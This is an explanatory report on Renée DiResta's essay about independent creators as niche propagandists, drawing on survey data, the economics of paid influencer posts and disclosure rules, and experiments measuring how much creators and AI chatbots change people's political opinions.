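# Renée DiResta's "The New Media Goliaths": influencers, mass media and the making of public belief

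## What the essay argues and the theory of propaganda it revises

*The New Media Goliaths* is an essay by Renée DiResta, an American researcher who studies propaganda on social media. Noema magazine published it on 1 June 2023, when DiResta was research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory; she is now an associate research professor at Georgetown University. She claims that independent creators with large and loyal followings now shape belief within narrow audiences much as newspapers and television networks once did for a whole country. She had a personal stake in the matter, because the journalist Matt Taibbi, whom she criticises in the essay, had called her "the public face of the Censorship-Industrial Complex" in a *Twitter Files* thread in March 2023. That was his name for an alliance of government agencies, researchers and technology companies that he accused of policing speech.

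### From Lippmann to the five filters

The essay centres on "the manufacture of consent", a phrase the American journalist Walter Lippmann used in 1922. He meant the work that leaders and experts do alongside the press to inform citizens about matters they lack the time or capacity to master. On DiResta's reading, Lippmann thought the all-competent citizen an illusion and "the public" a phantom, because people who share one world "think and feel in different ones". He found propaganda manipulative, even sinister, but believed that a democracy needed some of it to bridge its divisions.

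The philosopher John Dewey disagreed. He thought the public was real, though chaotic, and that a chosen few should not steer its opinions. A good press, he thought, would inform and connect people so that they could build a shared picture of reality. But both he and Lippmann saw a divided public as natural and dangerous. DiResta doubts that either man's solution would work today. Her doubt is understandable because Lippmann's requires authorities whom most people accept, and Dewey's requires a press that most people read.

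In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky used Lippmann's phrase as an accusation. They asked how a press with no official censor could still serve the powerful, and answered that news must pass through five filters before it reaches print.

The first filter is ownership. A profitable national weekly in Britain cost less than £1,000 to start in 1837, whereas the Sunday Express, launched in 1918, used up more than £2 million before it broke even. Such costs largely limit ownership of the press to rich people and large companies. The second filter is advertising, which supplies most of the income, so editors have reason to avoid subjects that advertisers dislike. The third is sourcing, because reporters depend on governments, businesses and the experts they fund. Herman and Chomsky counted the guests who discussed terrorism and defence on one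 American news programme over a year in the mid-1980s and found that 54% of those who weren't journalists were current or former government officials. The fourth is flak, which includes complaints, lawsuits, boycotts and threats from politicians. These cost money to answer and so discourage similar stories. The fifth was anticommunism, which they called a "national religion and control mechanism".

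DiResta lists the fifth filter as "fear", a label with some justification, since Chomsky himself widened the filter after the Cold War. But she also credits this filter with dividing people into "worthy" and "unworthy" victims, while Herman and Chomsky attribute that division to all five filters together. In their example from the early 1980s, American media gave great attention to the repression of trade unions in communist Poland and very little to similar repression in Turkey, a US ally. A newsroom that covered the Turkish story would have had to find sources at its own expense, and then face flak and irritated advertisers. DiResta's error is small, but the comparison between the two countries matters because it offers a way to test Herman and Chomsky's theory.

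The propaganda model does not require a conspiracy. Herman and Chomsky thought that journalists often worked "with complete integrity and goodwill" inside limits they could not see, and Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited* explains that they built the model to answer the charge of conspiracy theory. DiResta rightly complains that people online now remember it as a theory about a cabal. She keeps the book's interest in incentives.

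### How niche media come to reward propaganda

DiResta defines propaganda as information with an agenda, which a creator delivers to susceptible audiences to serve the creator's own purposes. Under this definition, propaganda doesn't require a government or a newspaper. Most of the essay explains why so many individuals now have the means and a motive to produce it.

Cheap publishing lets one person run a whole outlet, which DiResta calls a media-of-one. Substack (newsletters), Patreon (memberships) and OnlyFans (best known for adult performers) provide the tools and billing in return for a share of the revenue. Nobody needs a licence or a printing press, and readers distribute the work themselves when they press Like or Share. A political media-of-one resembles a newspaper's editorial page, but it has a single voice and is published without the rest of the newspaper.

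The audience was already splitting up as the internet let people gather in communities with their own trusted sources and accounts of events, or "bespoke realities". Targeted advertising let creators find those people wherever they lived. Some of the most visible communities share a distrust of mass media, which makes them a ready market for anyone who attacks it.

Another source of income is patronage, which comes directly from followers. In its early days, Substack offered advances to promising writers and rated candidates from one to four fire emojis based on their social media engagement. DiResta calls the whole arrangement the "four fire emoji" model. She infers that a newsletter has to attract attention before it can gain subscribers, and that sensation and moral outrage are the usual ways to get attention on social media.

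Keeping subscribers is even harder. People will pay for only a handful of creators, so a writer's most dangerous competitors are other newsletters with nearly the same opinions. Writers therefore have an incentive to tell readers what they want to hear and to keep them convinced that everybody else is deceiving them. DiResta's examples include Joseph Mercola, whom she calls a "pseudoscience peddler" and who sells a "Censored Library" to tens of thousands of subscribers at $5 a month. Taibbi advertised for freelancers to "Help Knock Out the Mainstream Propaganda Machine".

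| Filter | Mass media, according to Herman and Chomsky | Niche media, according to DiResta |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | High costs keep out all but the wealthy | Almost anyone can start an outlet |
| Advertising | Advertisers influence content | Subscribers pay, so writers please subscribers |
| Sourcing | Officials and funded experts dominate | Each niche has its own approved experts |
| Flak | A cost that deters editors | A selling point: "Subscribe to help us fight back!" |
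| Fear | Communism is the common enemy | The enemy is a neighbour with slightly different politics |

Herman and Chomsky worried about one national story crowding out the rest, whereas DiResta worries about many unconnected stories, each a piece of niche propaganda. She does not want the old system back, and she calls the fall in the cost of ownership unambiguously good.

### What direct payment does to a writer

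To illustrate the pressure with invented but plausible numbers, suppose a newsletter has 20,000 subscribers who each pay $5 a month. Of the $1.2 million they pay each year, the writer keeps $1.08 million after Substack's 10% cut, before card fees and tax. If the writer publishes something unwelcome and 5% of the subscribers cancel, the writer loses $54,000 a year. If an attack on the usual enemies would instead have attracted 1,000 new subscribers, the choice between the two articles is worth $108,000 a year to the writer.

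That is a strong temptation, but it hardly compels the writer, who still has $1.026 million after telling the truth. A writer with 1,000 subscribers who loses the same 5% gives up only $2,700, but out of an income of $54,000. The 5% figure matters most, and DiResta offers no data on how many readers leave over an article they dislike.

A journalist who covers the big technology platforms drew the opposite lesson in *What I learned from a year on Substack*. In earlier jobs, one bad quarter for advertising or the loss of an ally in management might have been enough to end the writer's employment. On Substack, thousands of readers would each have to decide independently to "fire" the writer, which gave the writer more freedom in choosing subjects. That security depends on readers acting independently. Members of the activist fandoms DiResta describes can leave together, so a writer who relies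 on such a group has much less security than one whose readers are scattered.

Substack argues that writers whose readers pay them directly have less reason to copy the polarisation of social media. DiResta answers that they must still find those readers on social media. This seems right for a newsletter that is trying to grow, but less so for an established one that relies on renewals.

In her answer, DiResta also assumes that Substack is just a delivery service. She wrote that it had no ads and no algorithmic curation, because every post goes to every subscriber's inbox. This describes the emails fairly, but it leaves out how readers discover newsletters, and on that point it was already out of date in June 2023. OutKick's *Elon Musk's Feud With Matt Tabbi Is A Win For Censorship* had reported that spring on the announcement of Notes, Substack's alternative to Twitter, and a feed of posts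 needs some rule for what to show first. Sean Highkin, who writes The Rose Garden Report, later told The Verge that Substack had featured him when he joined and "funneled a lot of traffic to me", as quoted in *To maintain their independence, publishers are fleeing Substack*. Staff may have picked Highkin by hand, but either way the claim about curation no longer holds for the whole platform in 2026. The claim about ads is harder to settle and is safest read as a statement about 2023.

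### One creator, or a new kind of company?

One of DiResta's examples is Steven Crowder, a right-wing commentator with nearly 6 million YouTube subscribers. In January 2023 Crowder published a video about a $50 million contract that a major conservative outlet, later identified as The Daily Wire, had offered him. He called it a "slave contract" because it would have penalised him if YouTube or another large platform ruled his videos ineligible to earn money. He also told viewers that many of the people running right-leaning media were working against them. Followers took up the story on Twitter under the hashtag #BigCon.

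DiResta takes the size of the offer as evidence that Crowder, who presented himself as a David, was negotiating as a Goliath. The case does show that grievance sells and that a popular creator can bargain hard. But the $50 million was The Daily Wire's to offer, and a company that can promise so much to one performer looks rather like a television network signing a star. The clause that Crowder objected to points to a further source of power, YouTube's rules on which videos may make money. Those rules resemble an indirect form of the advertising filter that Herman and Chomsky described.

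Taibbi's newsletter is also no longer a media-of-one. By November 2026, Reletter's *Racket News* page listed Taibbi, the novelist Walter Kirn, another named contributor and unnamed staff. In *Journalism is dead, long live journalism*, Berenson admired how Taibbi was expanding the newsletter and quoted a new editor's promise of "old school journalistic standards". Creators who start alone may often go on to build something more like a newsroom.

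ZNetwork's *Invisible Rulers*, a review from the left of DiResta's 2024 book of that name, goes further and dismisses as absurd the idea that American media have become more democratic. It argues that rival groups of business owners and politicians still control distribution, and that the 1988 model still works. The review underrates how cheap publishing has become. Its objection is stronger when applied to reach, and DiResta has since supplied some of the evidence for it.

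In *Invisible Rulers* (2024), DiResta replaced the lone creator with a three-part model of influencer, algorithm and crowd. The title comes from Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, who wrote that unseen people make up the public's mind. In *Understanding the People Who Turn Lies Into Reality* (2024), she told Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, that no part of the system can exist without the other two. One of her examples is a comic performer whom Facebook promoted heavily. After the performer moved into spam videos, Facebook changed what it promoted. Engagement fell almost to zero, and the performer went back to guessing what the algorithm would reward next. The 2023 essay mostly mentions algorithms in passing, as one more audience for creators to please, but the Facebook example suggests that algorithms have more control over creators than that.

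### The definition, the examples and Taibbi's defence

"Information with an agenda" is a broad definition. It would include a cancer charity's appeal, most opinion columns and DiResta's own essay, which she hopes will make readers harder to fool. The words "susceptible audiences" might narrow it, but she gives no way to tell a susceptible audience from a persuaded one. She acknowledged the difficulty in Long Lead's *The machinery of modern propaganda*, where she granted that the ambiguity between ethical persuasion and manipulation "is still with us". She has a decent reason for preferring the broad word "propaganda". She told Hendrix that people had stretched "misinformation" to cover claims, especially about COVID-19, whose truth nobody yet knew. When the facts are still unsettled, an agenda is easier to spot than a falsehood, though agendas are also much more common.

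DiResta also wavers on motive. Herman and Chomsky describe journalists who believe in what they do. DiResta describes creators as responding to incentives in one paragraph, but in another she says they are "masquerading as virtuous truth-tellers". That would mean they know they aren't telling the truth, which can't be inferred from their incentives alone.

DiResta also offers nothing like the comparison of Poland and Turkey. A comparable test might take two writers with similar politics, one living on subscriptions and the other on a newspaper salary, and compare how they covered the same events. Her examples lean right. They include Crowder, Mercola, a group of prominent vaccine sceptics, and Taibbi, a former Rolling Stone writer who, in ZNetwork's account, has moved to the right. If the incentives explain these writers' habits, left-wing newsletters should show the same habits, but she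 names none. A year later she told Hendrix that trolling was no longer confined to the right, citing the jokes Democrats spread about JD Vance, but that remark is about campaign tactics and does not test how subscription income affects a writer.

Taibbi had answered much of this in advance. Racket News' *In Defense Of Substack* (2021) replies to Sarah Roberts, a UCLA professor who, as Taibbi understood her, had accused Substack's stars of cashing in on trust they had earned in traditional newsrooms. Taibbi pointed out that he and Glenn Greenwald, another prominent Substack writer, had started as independents, and said he learned there that audiences judge a reporter by care and accuracy. He argued that newspapers had squandered their own credibility by repeating false claims about Iraqi weapons and then promoting people who had got the story most wrong. He also listed work that subscribers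 had paid for, including long reported features on the 2020 bailout and interviews with people whom the platforms had removed. In Racket News' *Another Humorous Substack Panic*, he attributed the success of independents to the decline of mainstream news. His stated model is I. F. Stone, a twentieth-century investigative reporter who, he writes, got by on "a small base of subscribers".

Stone's newsletter is an awkward precedent for DiResta because patronage supported it for years without help from social media. This suggests that any harm comes more from seeking attention than from subscriptions. Her theory may also apply to the old press. Taibbi complained that audiences forgive mainstream outlets their mistakes "so long as they're wrong about the 'right' targets". If he is right, any outlet that depends on a partisan audience is rewarded for flattering its readers, and the media-of-one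 is only the purest case.

Taibbi's faith that readers punish carelessness is harder to accept because of his quarrel with DiResta. Elon Musk, after buying Twitter, had given Taibbi access to internal company documents. In a March 2023 *Twitter Files* thread, Taibbi wrote that the Election Integrity Partnership, a project in which DiResta was research manager, had got nearly 22 million tweets labelled before the 2020 election. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) replied in a letter that the partnership had analysed 21,897,364 tweets and identified 2,890 of them as violations of Twitter's rules. Taibbi had also added a letter to the acronym of the Center for Internet Security, a private body, and so misidentified it as a federal agency. The Democrats were hostile to him, but he admitted the acronym error on television and deleted the tweet. More than three years later, Racket News still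 had tens of thousands of paying subscribers. That total does not show how many people left or joined over the affair, but the mistakes clearly did not ruin him.

DiResta is also at fault for writing in the essay that Taibbi devotes many posts to "imaginary cabals" without telling readers that he had recently put her at the centre of one. The accusation had consequences by then. According to ZNetwork, harassment of DiResta and her colleagues, a congressional investigation and a lawsuit followed Taibbi's testimony to Congress. ZNetwork's review also says her book concedes that Taibbi and his collaborators had a few legitimate concerns. The dispute was still going on in August 2026, when DiResta published *Matt Taibbi and Mike Benz*, a transcript of a 2023 audio conversation in which Benz, a former State Department official, gave Taibbi his version of her role.

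### Awareness as the remedy

The essay ends by proposing that "perhaps" explaining how the incentives have changed will make the public less susceptible to what niche media produce. DiResta does not call for regulation or the redesign of platforms, although by 2024 she had come to regard design as the most immediate means of change. Her own diagnosis gives reason to doubt that awareness will help. She suspects that some followers of niche media already believe they have escaped propaganda, and a warning about other people's hidden motives is what drew them in. Readers who learn to ask who profits from a story may ask this only about outlets they already dislike. The essay does not mention AI, and the only technology it discusses is the recommendation systems and advertising tools that help creators find a following.

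## Surveys and income figures: how many people follow influencers and whom they trust

DiResta refers to "a profitable niche media ecosystem with a reach commensurate with mass media". This claim covers all niche creators combined, and it is easier to defend than the essay's title, which suggests that individual creators have become giants. Surveys are a fair test of the first claim. Testing the second also requires income figures and campaign finance records, which show that some of the money comes from people other than followers.

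### The size of the audience

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025. Its *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that 21% of adults regularly got news from news influencers, the same share as a year earlier. Pew defined news influencers in its question as people with a large social media following who often post about news, politics or social issues. Answers varied greatly by age but hardly at all by party. The table shows these results alongside other figures from August 2025 and from a Pew survey in August 2026.

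| Source of news | Question | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| News influencers on social media | Regularly (2025) | 21% (under 30: 38%; 65 and over: 8%) |
| Television | Often / sometimes (2026) | 31% / 32% |
| Any digital device | Often / sometimes (2026) | 59% / 28% |
| News websites or apps | At least sometimes (2026) | More than half |
| Email newsletters | At least sometimes (2025) | 30% |

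"Regularly" does not match either "often" or "sometimes", so the comparison is rough. Still, television is clearly ahead among adults as a whole. In 2025, 34% of adults said they preferred to get news from television, followed by 21% who preferred news websites and apps. Among people under 30, the gap is probably much narrower and may have closed. The trend also favours creators, since Pew Research Center found that more Americans got news from social media in 2026 than in 2025.

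The audience looks much larger when the survey question is looser. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, cite a 2026 survey in which most Americans got at least some news from content creators on social media. A person could meet that definition by watching one clip. The 21% figure is a better guide to habit, but it isn't precise, because 69% of the people who regularly get news from influencers mostly happen to come across it, and people are bad at remembering things they did not go looking for.

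All these figures describe influencers as a group. When Pew Research Center asked Americans to name a news influencer, there was no consensus. A few individuals do have enormous followings, such as Carlos Eduardo Espina, a progressive creator with more than 14 million followers on TikTok. But follower counts don't measure how many people watch a given video, let alone believe it. Influencers as a group have roughly the reach the essay claims, at least among young people, but most individual influencers don't.

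Even fewer people seem to support writers financially. Pew Research Center reports that only 7% of adults had paid or given money to a news newsletter in the past year, and 3% preferred newsletters to other ways of getting news. Some of those newsletters presumably come from newspapers, so the figures may overstate support for independent writers. The survey question about influencers, by contrast, covers only social media and so misses people who read a Substack writer by email. Even allowing for that, the paying readers who supply the incentive in DiResta's theory are a small minority of the audience for online news.

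### Trust is a separate question

Young adults are the most likely to get news from social media and to trust it, according to a December 2025 Pew essay listed by Longterm Wiki. Everything PR News, a trade site, reports that they trust information from social media about as much as they trust national news outlets. Information on social media includes posts by friends, strangers and newspapers, so trust in it is not the same as trust in influencers. The site also reports that trust in national outlets has dropped sharply among Americans generally, which may explain why the two levels of trust are close.

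Trust in established news has also fallen internationally. A Reuters Institute (2026) survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found trust in news at its lowest since measurement began in 2015. This fits the essay's claim that distrust created an opening for new suppliers, but it doesn't establish that people began trusting anyone else instead.

The reasons people give for following influencers only partly fit DiResta's account. In the 2025 Pew data, 54% of regular users said a major reason was that influencers help them understand events, and the same share cited speed on breaking news. Authenticity came next at 49%. Only 39% cited shared opinions or values, though people may be reluctant to admit to that reason. Just 23% cited a feeling of connection with the influencer, which would be surprising if the audience were largely devoted fans.

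More surprisingly, shared opinions were a major reason for 52% of users aged 50 and over, but only 35% of younger users. If creators make a living by telling people what they want to hear, their most receptive audience may be older people, who are the least likely to follow influencers. The typical young user comes across a post by chance in a feed, more because of the algorithm than because of loyalty to a creator. This supports the three-part model in DiResta's 2024 book better than it supports the 2023 essay's focus on the lone creator.

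### Chatbots and the loss of the front page

The Reuters Institute also reports that social media and video networks have overtaken television and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used way to get news. Publishers have therefore lost control of the place where most people see their work. The finding does not mean that creators have overtaken journalists, because news organisations post on those networks too.

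AI chatbots are a newer way to get news. Weekly use for this purpose rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in the 2026 report, according to The Decoder, but only 1% of people called chatbots their main source. Use was 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest group. It was 18% among self-described news lovers, who probably read several sources already, so many of them are likely adding a chatbot rather than replacing another source.

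None of these surveys followed the same people over time to see what they stopped using. The indirect evidence suggests that chatbots are more likely to draw people away from publishers than from creators. Creators became more prominent in the same year that chatbot use grew, so there is little sign of chatbots taking their audience. Publishers depend more on people looking for an answer to a question. When news breaks, 28% of Americans turn first to a search engine, according to PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026), and a chatbot can answer many of the same questions without sending the reader to an article. A creator who appeals through personality or speed is harder to replace. Chatbots still need somebody's reporting, and Everything PR News notes that the AI search company Perplexity now pays to license articles from the newspaper group Gannett.

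### What subscribers pay and what campaigns pay

The essay says that a newsletter at $5 a month can bring its author a seven-figure salary. Earning $1 million a year at that price takes about 18,500 subscribers after Substack's cut. Joseph Mercola, the seller of the "Censored Library", had tens of thousands of subscribers at that price when DiResta wrote, so he was probably earning more than that. Such figures come from the top of the market, because writers who fail to find subscribers seldom publish their earnings. A high income also doesn't require wide reach, since 18,500 people would fit into one large basketball arena.

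The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, traced campaign payments to influencers in the 2026 midterm elections. The billionaire Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, paid Espina a total of $400,000. That equals a year's income from roughly 7,400 newsletter subscribers, or about three cents for each of Espina's TikTok followers. Avery Cyrus, a lifestyle creator with 9.5 million followers, received $25,000 from a rival campaign for what appeared to be a single post.

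Sponsorship therefore rewards a large audience even if its members care little, unlike patronage, which rewards a small, devoted one. Patronage explains least about the income of the creators whose reach comes closest to a television network's. DiResta built her theory on subscribers, though her essay notes that platforms had long offered sponsorships and shared advertising revenue, and that successful propagandists were growing close to politicians and billionaires.

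One person can also earn both kinds of income. Jessica Reed Kraus, who has 441,000 subscribers on Substack, said in the Miami Herald's *Political money is flowing to influencers. But from whom?* that she received several offers of paid work every week. "You get talking points you can seamlessly weave into your own content," she said. In March 2026 she labelled a post criticising a Times journalist as a paid partnership, then deleted the post within hours after someone urged her to by text message. Dozens of popular accounts had made the same criticism, but only her post had a label.

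Undisclosed money does not refute the patronage theory, but it means an influencer has to satisfy a hidden sponsor while still appearing to serve the followers, whose trust the sponsor is paying for. This is closer to the advertising filter that Herman and Chomsky described than to anything in the four fire emoji model. Hidden sponsorship is worse in one respect, because newspaper readers could at least see the advertisements.

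Followers do push back when they notice. In hundreds of comments under Espina's posts, they asked why a creator living in Texas had suddenly taken up a Californian candidate. Josh Greene, a left-wing creator paid by at least seven politicians or outside groups, offers the usual defence that he accepts money only from candidates he would support anyway. A paid creator can still be sincere, but Greene at first criticised Steyer, who later paid him $21,500. A fee can also determine which of many acceptable candidates a creator makes videos about.

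NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) gives some idea of how many influencers would take such a deal. The company, which rates the reliability of news sites, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers, offering up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate if they kept the payment secret. Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to the secrecy and five declined, according to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). NewsGuard counts the 21 as having agreed. That slightly overstates the result, since people who express interest by email may not go on to make the video, but 21 out of 60 is still a lot for a first message from a stranger.

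Sponsors other than candidates also pay influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X whom sponsors had probably paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship.

### Why viewers are not told

*Paid to Post*, a 2026 study from the Center for Democracy & Technology, maps this trade. Linzer and colleagues base their article on it, describing an opaque, multimillion-dollar industry in which talent agencies, marketing firms and specialist political brokers stand between the person who pays and the person who posts. The number of intermediaries matters because each can hide who hired it. Steyer's campaign hired a strategy firm, which hired another company, which paid Greene through his agency.

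According to The Nightly's *The new dark money*, no federal rule requires influencers to disclose that a campaign paid them for a post. The Federal Trade Commission makes influencers disclose payments for promoting commercial products but exempts political messages. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires a campaign to disclose that it paid a platform to show an influencer's post to more people, but doesn't require the influencer to disclose being paid for the post itself.

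Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chair, defended this by arguing that the US Constitution protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech. He also thought rules for influencers would be impractical. The practical objection has some merit, but the constitutional argument is somewhat too broad, because it would also count against the disclaimers campaigns already have to put on television spots and mailers.

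Only four states require influencers to disclose paid political messages, and their rules cover only state and local races. California has such a law, but reporters found three TikTok posts with no disclosure from influencers on the payroll of Katie Porter, another candidate for governor. In seven more, the disclosure was in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as possibly offensive. One of those influencers said he and the campaign had put the disclosure in the comments because TikTok bans paid political posts and removes them. The ban thus gave creators a reason to hide the disclosure that state law required. California's regulator investigated undisclosed posts for Steyer and closed the case without fines.

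Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to say so clearly. He concedes that campaigns could still hide payments behind layers of vendors. Nonprofit groups that don't have to report their spending are another gap, and job titles can also obscure payments. Espina said he needed no disclaimer because Steyer had hired him as a consultant on Latino issues. A congressional candidate in New York listed a $300 payment to Greene as "staff salary", although Greene was not on the staff.

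Disclosure might not satisfy the public. Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 Rainey Center survey in which 48% of respondents opposed letting campaigns pay influencers even when the payments are disclosed.

### Creators and newsrooms change places

DiResta's contrast between niche and mass media depends on being able to tell them apart, which audiences often can't do. Among Americans who regularly get news from influencers, 52% think most of theirs are independent of any news organisation, but 17% describe an even mix and 21% are not sure. Much of what independent creators discuss also begins in a newsroom. The criticism that Kraus joined concerned an article the Times had not yet published, and Times reporters found the influencers' fees in campaign records.

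Influencers are also developing some of the old press's dependencies. Schiffrin (2026), in *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent*, found that the office of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, runs a group on the messaging app Signal for selected influencers. The city also pays others through marketing agencies to publicise its services, and disclosure on the videos is inconsistent. The Signal group lets favoured influencers hear from city hall first, which closely resembles the sourcing filter that Herman and Chomsky described in 1988.

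In *How to Engage with New Media*, DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell (2026) urge nonprofit organisations to master new media if they want to remain effective. This advice is in slight tension with the 2023 essay. If the incentives of niche media push people towards propaganda, they will also push careful institutions that join in.

Bari Weiss has worked in both mass and niche media. She wrote opinion pieces and recruited other contributors at The New York Times before founding The Free Press, which began as a Substack newsletter and also publishes videos on YouTube. Drilled, a hostile critic, refuses to call The Free Press an outlet and stresses that Weiss was never a reporter. In October 2025 Paramount, the owner of CBS, bought The Free Press and made Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. The purchase supports DiResta's view that a niche publication can gain real power. It also suggests that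 a television network still had something to offer a writer with a large and loyal readership.

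## Experiments and case studies: when influencers and AI change minds or set the agenda

Audience and income figures do not show whether influencers change people's minds. People tend to follow creators they already agree with, so a progressive creator would have progressive followers even if the videos had no effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who follows whom.

### Paying people to follow creators

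Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, ran an experiment during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and in August recommended five new creators to most of them. Some people got creators who covered politics from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. Others got lifestyle, food or comedy creators who occasionally included a progressive message about policy. A placebo group got creators who avoided politics. A control group got no recommendations, and another group received similar progressive messages by text and email.

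Recommendations alone raised viewing only modestly, so the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine fortnightly quizzes they passed. The questions covered the creators' non-political material so that the quizzes themselves taught no politics. Participants offered the money watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator by the end of December. The main results come from these three quiz groups, each of which began with only about 360 people.

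Shortly before the election, people following either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of the placebo group. A shift of that size would move someone at the midpoint of public opinion past about 4% of other people. In January, when participants could direct donations to causes, the same groups favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by around 10 percentage points more than the others did. Those following the openly political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Chmel and colleagues found no effect on turnout, protest or other political activity.

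The comparison with the placebo group somewhat overstates the progressive creators' effect, because that group moved to the right. The researchers' best explanation is that the quizzes led left-leaning young people to spend more time on social media when conservative content was doing well there. The donation result is more robust because it also holds in comparison with the control group. All the quiz groups, including the placebo group, ended up knowing more about politics, so following creators can inform people and shift their opinions at the same time.

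Some of the authors manage the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that pays creators to make educational videos about policy. It supplied all 20 of the mostly apolitical creators and six of the political ones. Those authors had no access to the data, and the team registered its main analyses in advance, which removes most of the concern about bias.

The experiment is useful for DiResta's argument because it shows that progressive creators can move opinion too, whereas her own examples lean right. It tests whether creators persuade people, which she mostly assumes, but not whether subscriptions push creators towards propaganda. None of the participants was a paying subscriber, and most of the creators' income probably came from elsewhere.

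Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be a lower bound, because people who choose a creator form a stronger bond than people who are paid to follow one. That is plausible for the bond, but people who choose a political creator often agree with the creator already, so their views have less room to change. Outside an experiment, they also don't earn up to $180 for paying attention. Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025), whom Chmel and colleagues cite, found no change in attitudes in a month-long experiment with college students.

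They also mention a study by Kim and York (2025) on a question DiResta left open: how followers react to something unwelcome. Kim and York identified people who had commented on Instagram influencers' posts often and for a long time. When those influencers suddenly turned political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began, these loyal followers disengaged. This supports DiResta's view that followers can discipline a creator, although losing comments harms a creator less than losing subscriptions.

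### Does trust explain the effect?

The mostly apolitical creators changed views on policy about as much as the political creators did, with far less political material. Chmel and colleagues classified about 20% of the mostly apolitical creators' videos as touching on politics, compared with 77% for the political creators, who also posted more. That works out to roughly 23 political videos per mostly apolitical creator and nearly 150 per political creator.

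The researchers attribute these effects to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and the effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed. If this is right, a cooking channel that mentions drug prices twice a month may persuade people more efficiently than a channel that attacks Republicans every day.

But the researchers could not randomise trust as they did creators, and people may come to trust a creator because they found the argument convincing. The first few videos on a subject may also have most of the effect and later ones add little, in which case the apolitical creators would look efficient whether or not anyone trusted them more. The text and email messages generally had smaller effects than the videos, but they also demanded much less attention, so either the messenger or the amount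 of attention could explain the difference. Trust probably matters, but there is firmer evidence that people have to watch the videos to be influenced by them.

### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments with AI show how much persuasion is possible without such a bond. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with a human or an AI for text conversations, without telling them which. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

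AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, by 8.2 points over randomly chosen members of the public, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were not significantly more persuasive than before.

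The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more claims persuaded more.

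Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false. This casts some doubt on Taibbi's belief that audiences judge a reporter by care and accuracy. It does not refute that belief, because a newsletter's readers have years to notice mistakes, but it gives little reason to expect readers to punish mistakes quickly.

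In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7p compared with a conversation about something else, and AI raised it by 21p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but they don't normally work by typing to strangers.

Most of the effect on opinion later disappeared. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had found that between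 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month, which made AI persuasion seem more durable than it does now.

AI's persuasiveness does not seem to depend on people mistaking it for a human. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies in which researchers told every participant they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them. The messages themselves seem to have persuaded participants, rather than any special belief in the machine's authority.

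David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, which he called a high bar. Creators already have followers who come back regularly without being paid to, and a small effect that a creator renews every week could matter more than a large one that fades. Nobody has yet compared chatbots and creators on the same people and the same issue, so the size of any advantage for creators remains a guess.

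### More propaganda, of disputed quality

Propagandists who use AI mostly publish articles and videos and hope that somebody looks, and they rarely hold anyone's attention for long. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article for Lawfare, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether the campaigns influence the public. Her examples of production include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to mass-produce articles.

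The claim about quality is more contentious. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence operations and concluded that AI had increased their speed and scale while the quality stayed low. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them posing as news outlets, and sometimes left its AI prompts in the published articles. A Chinese network that recycled state television reports failed to remove the broadcaster's logo from some of its pictures. Judging by public counts of likes, shares and comments, few of these operations reached many real people.

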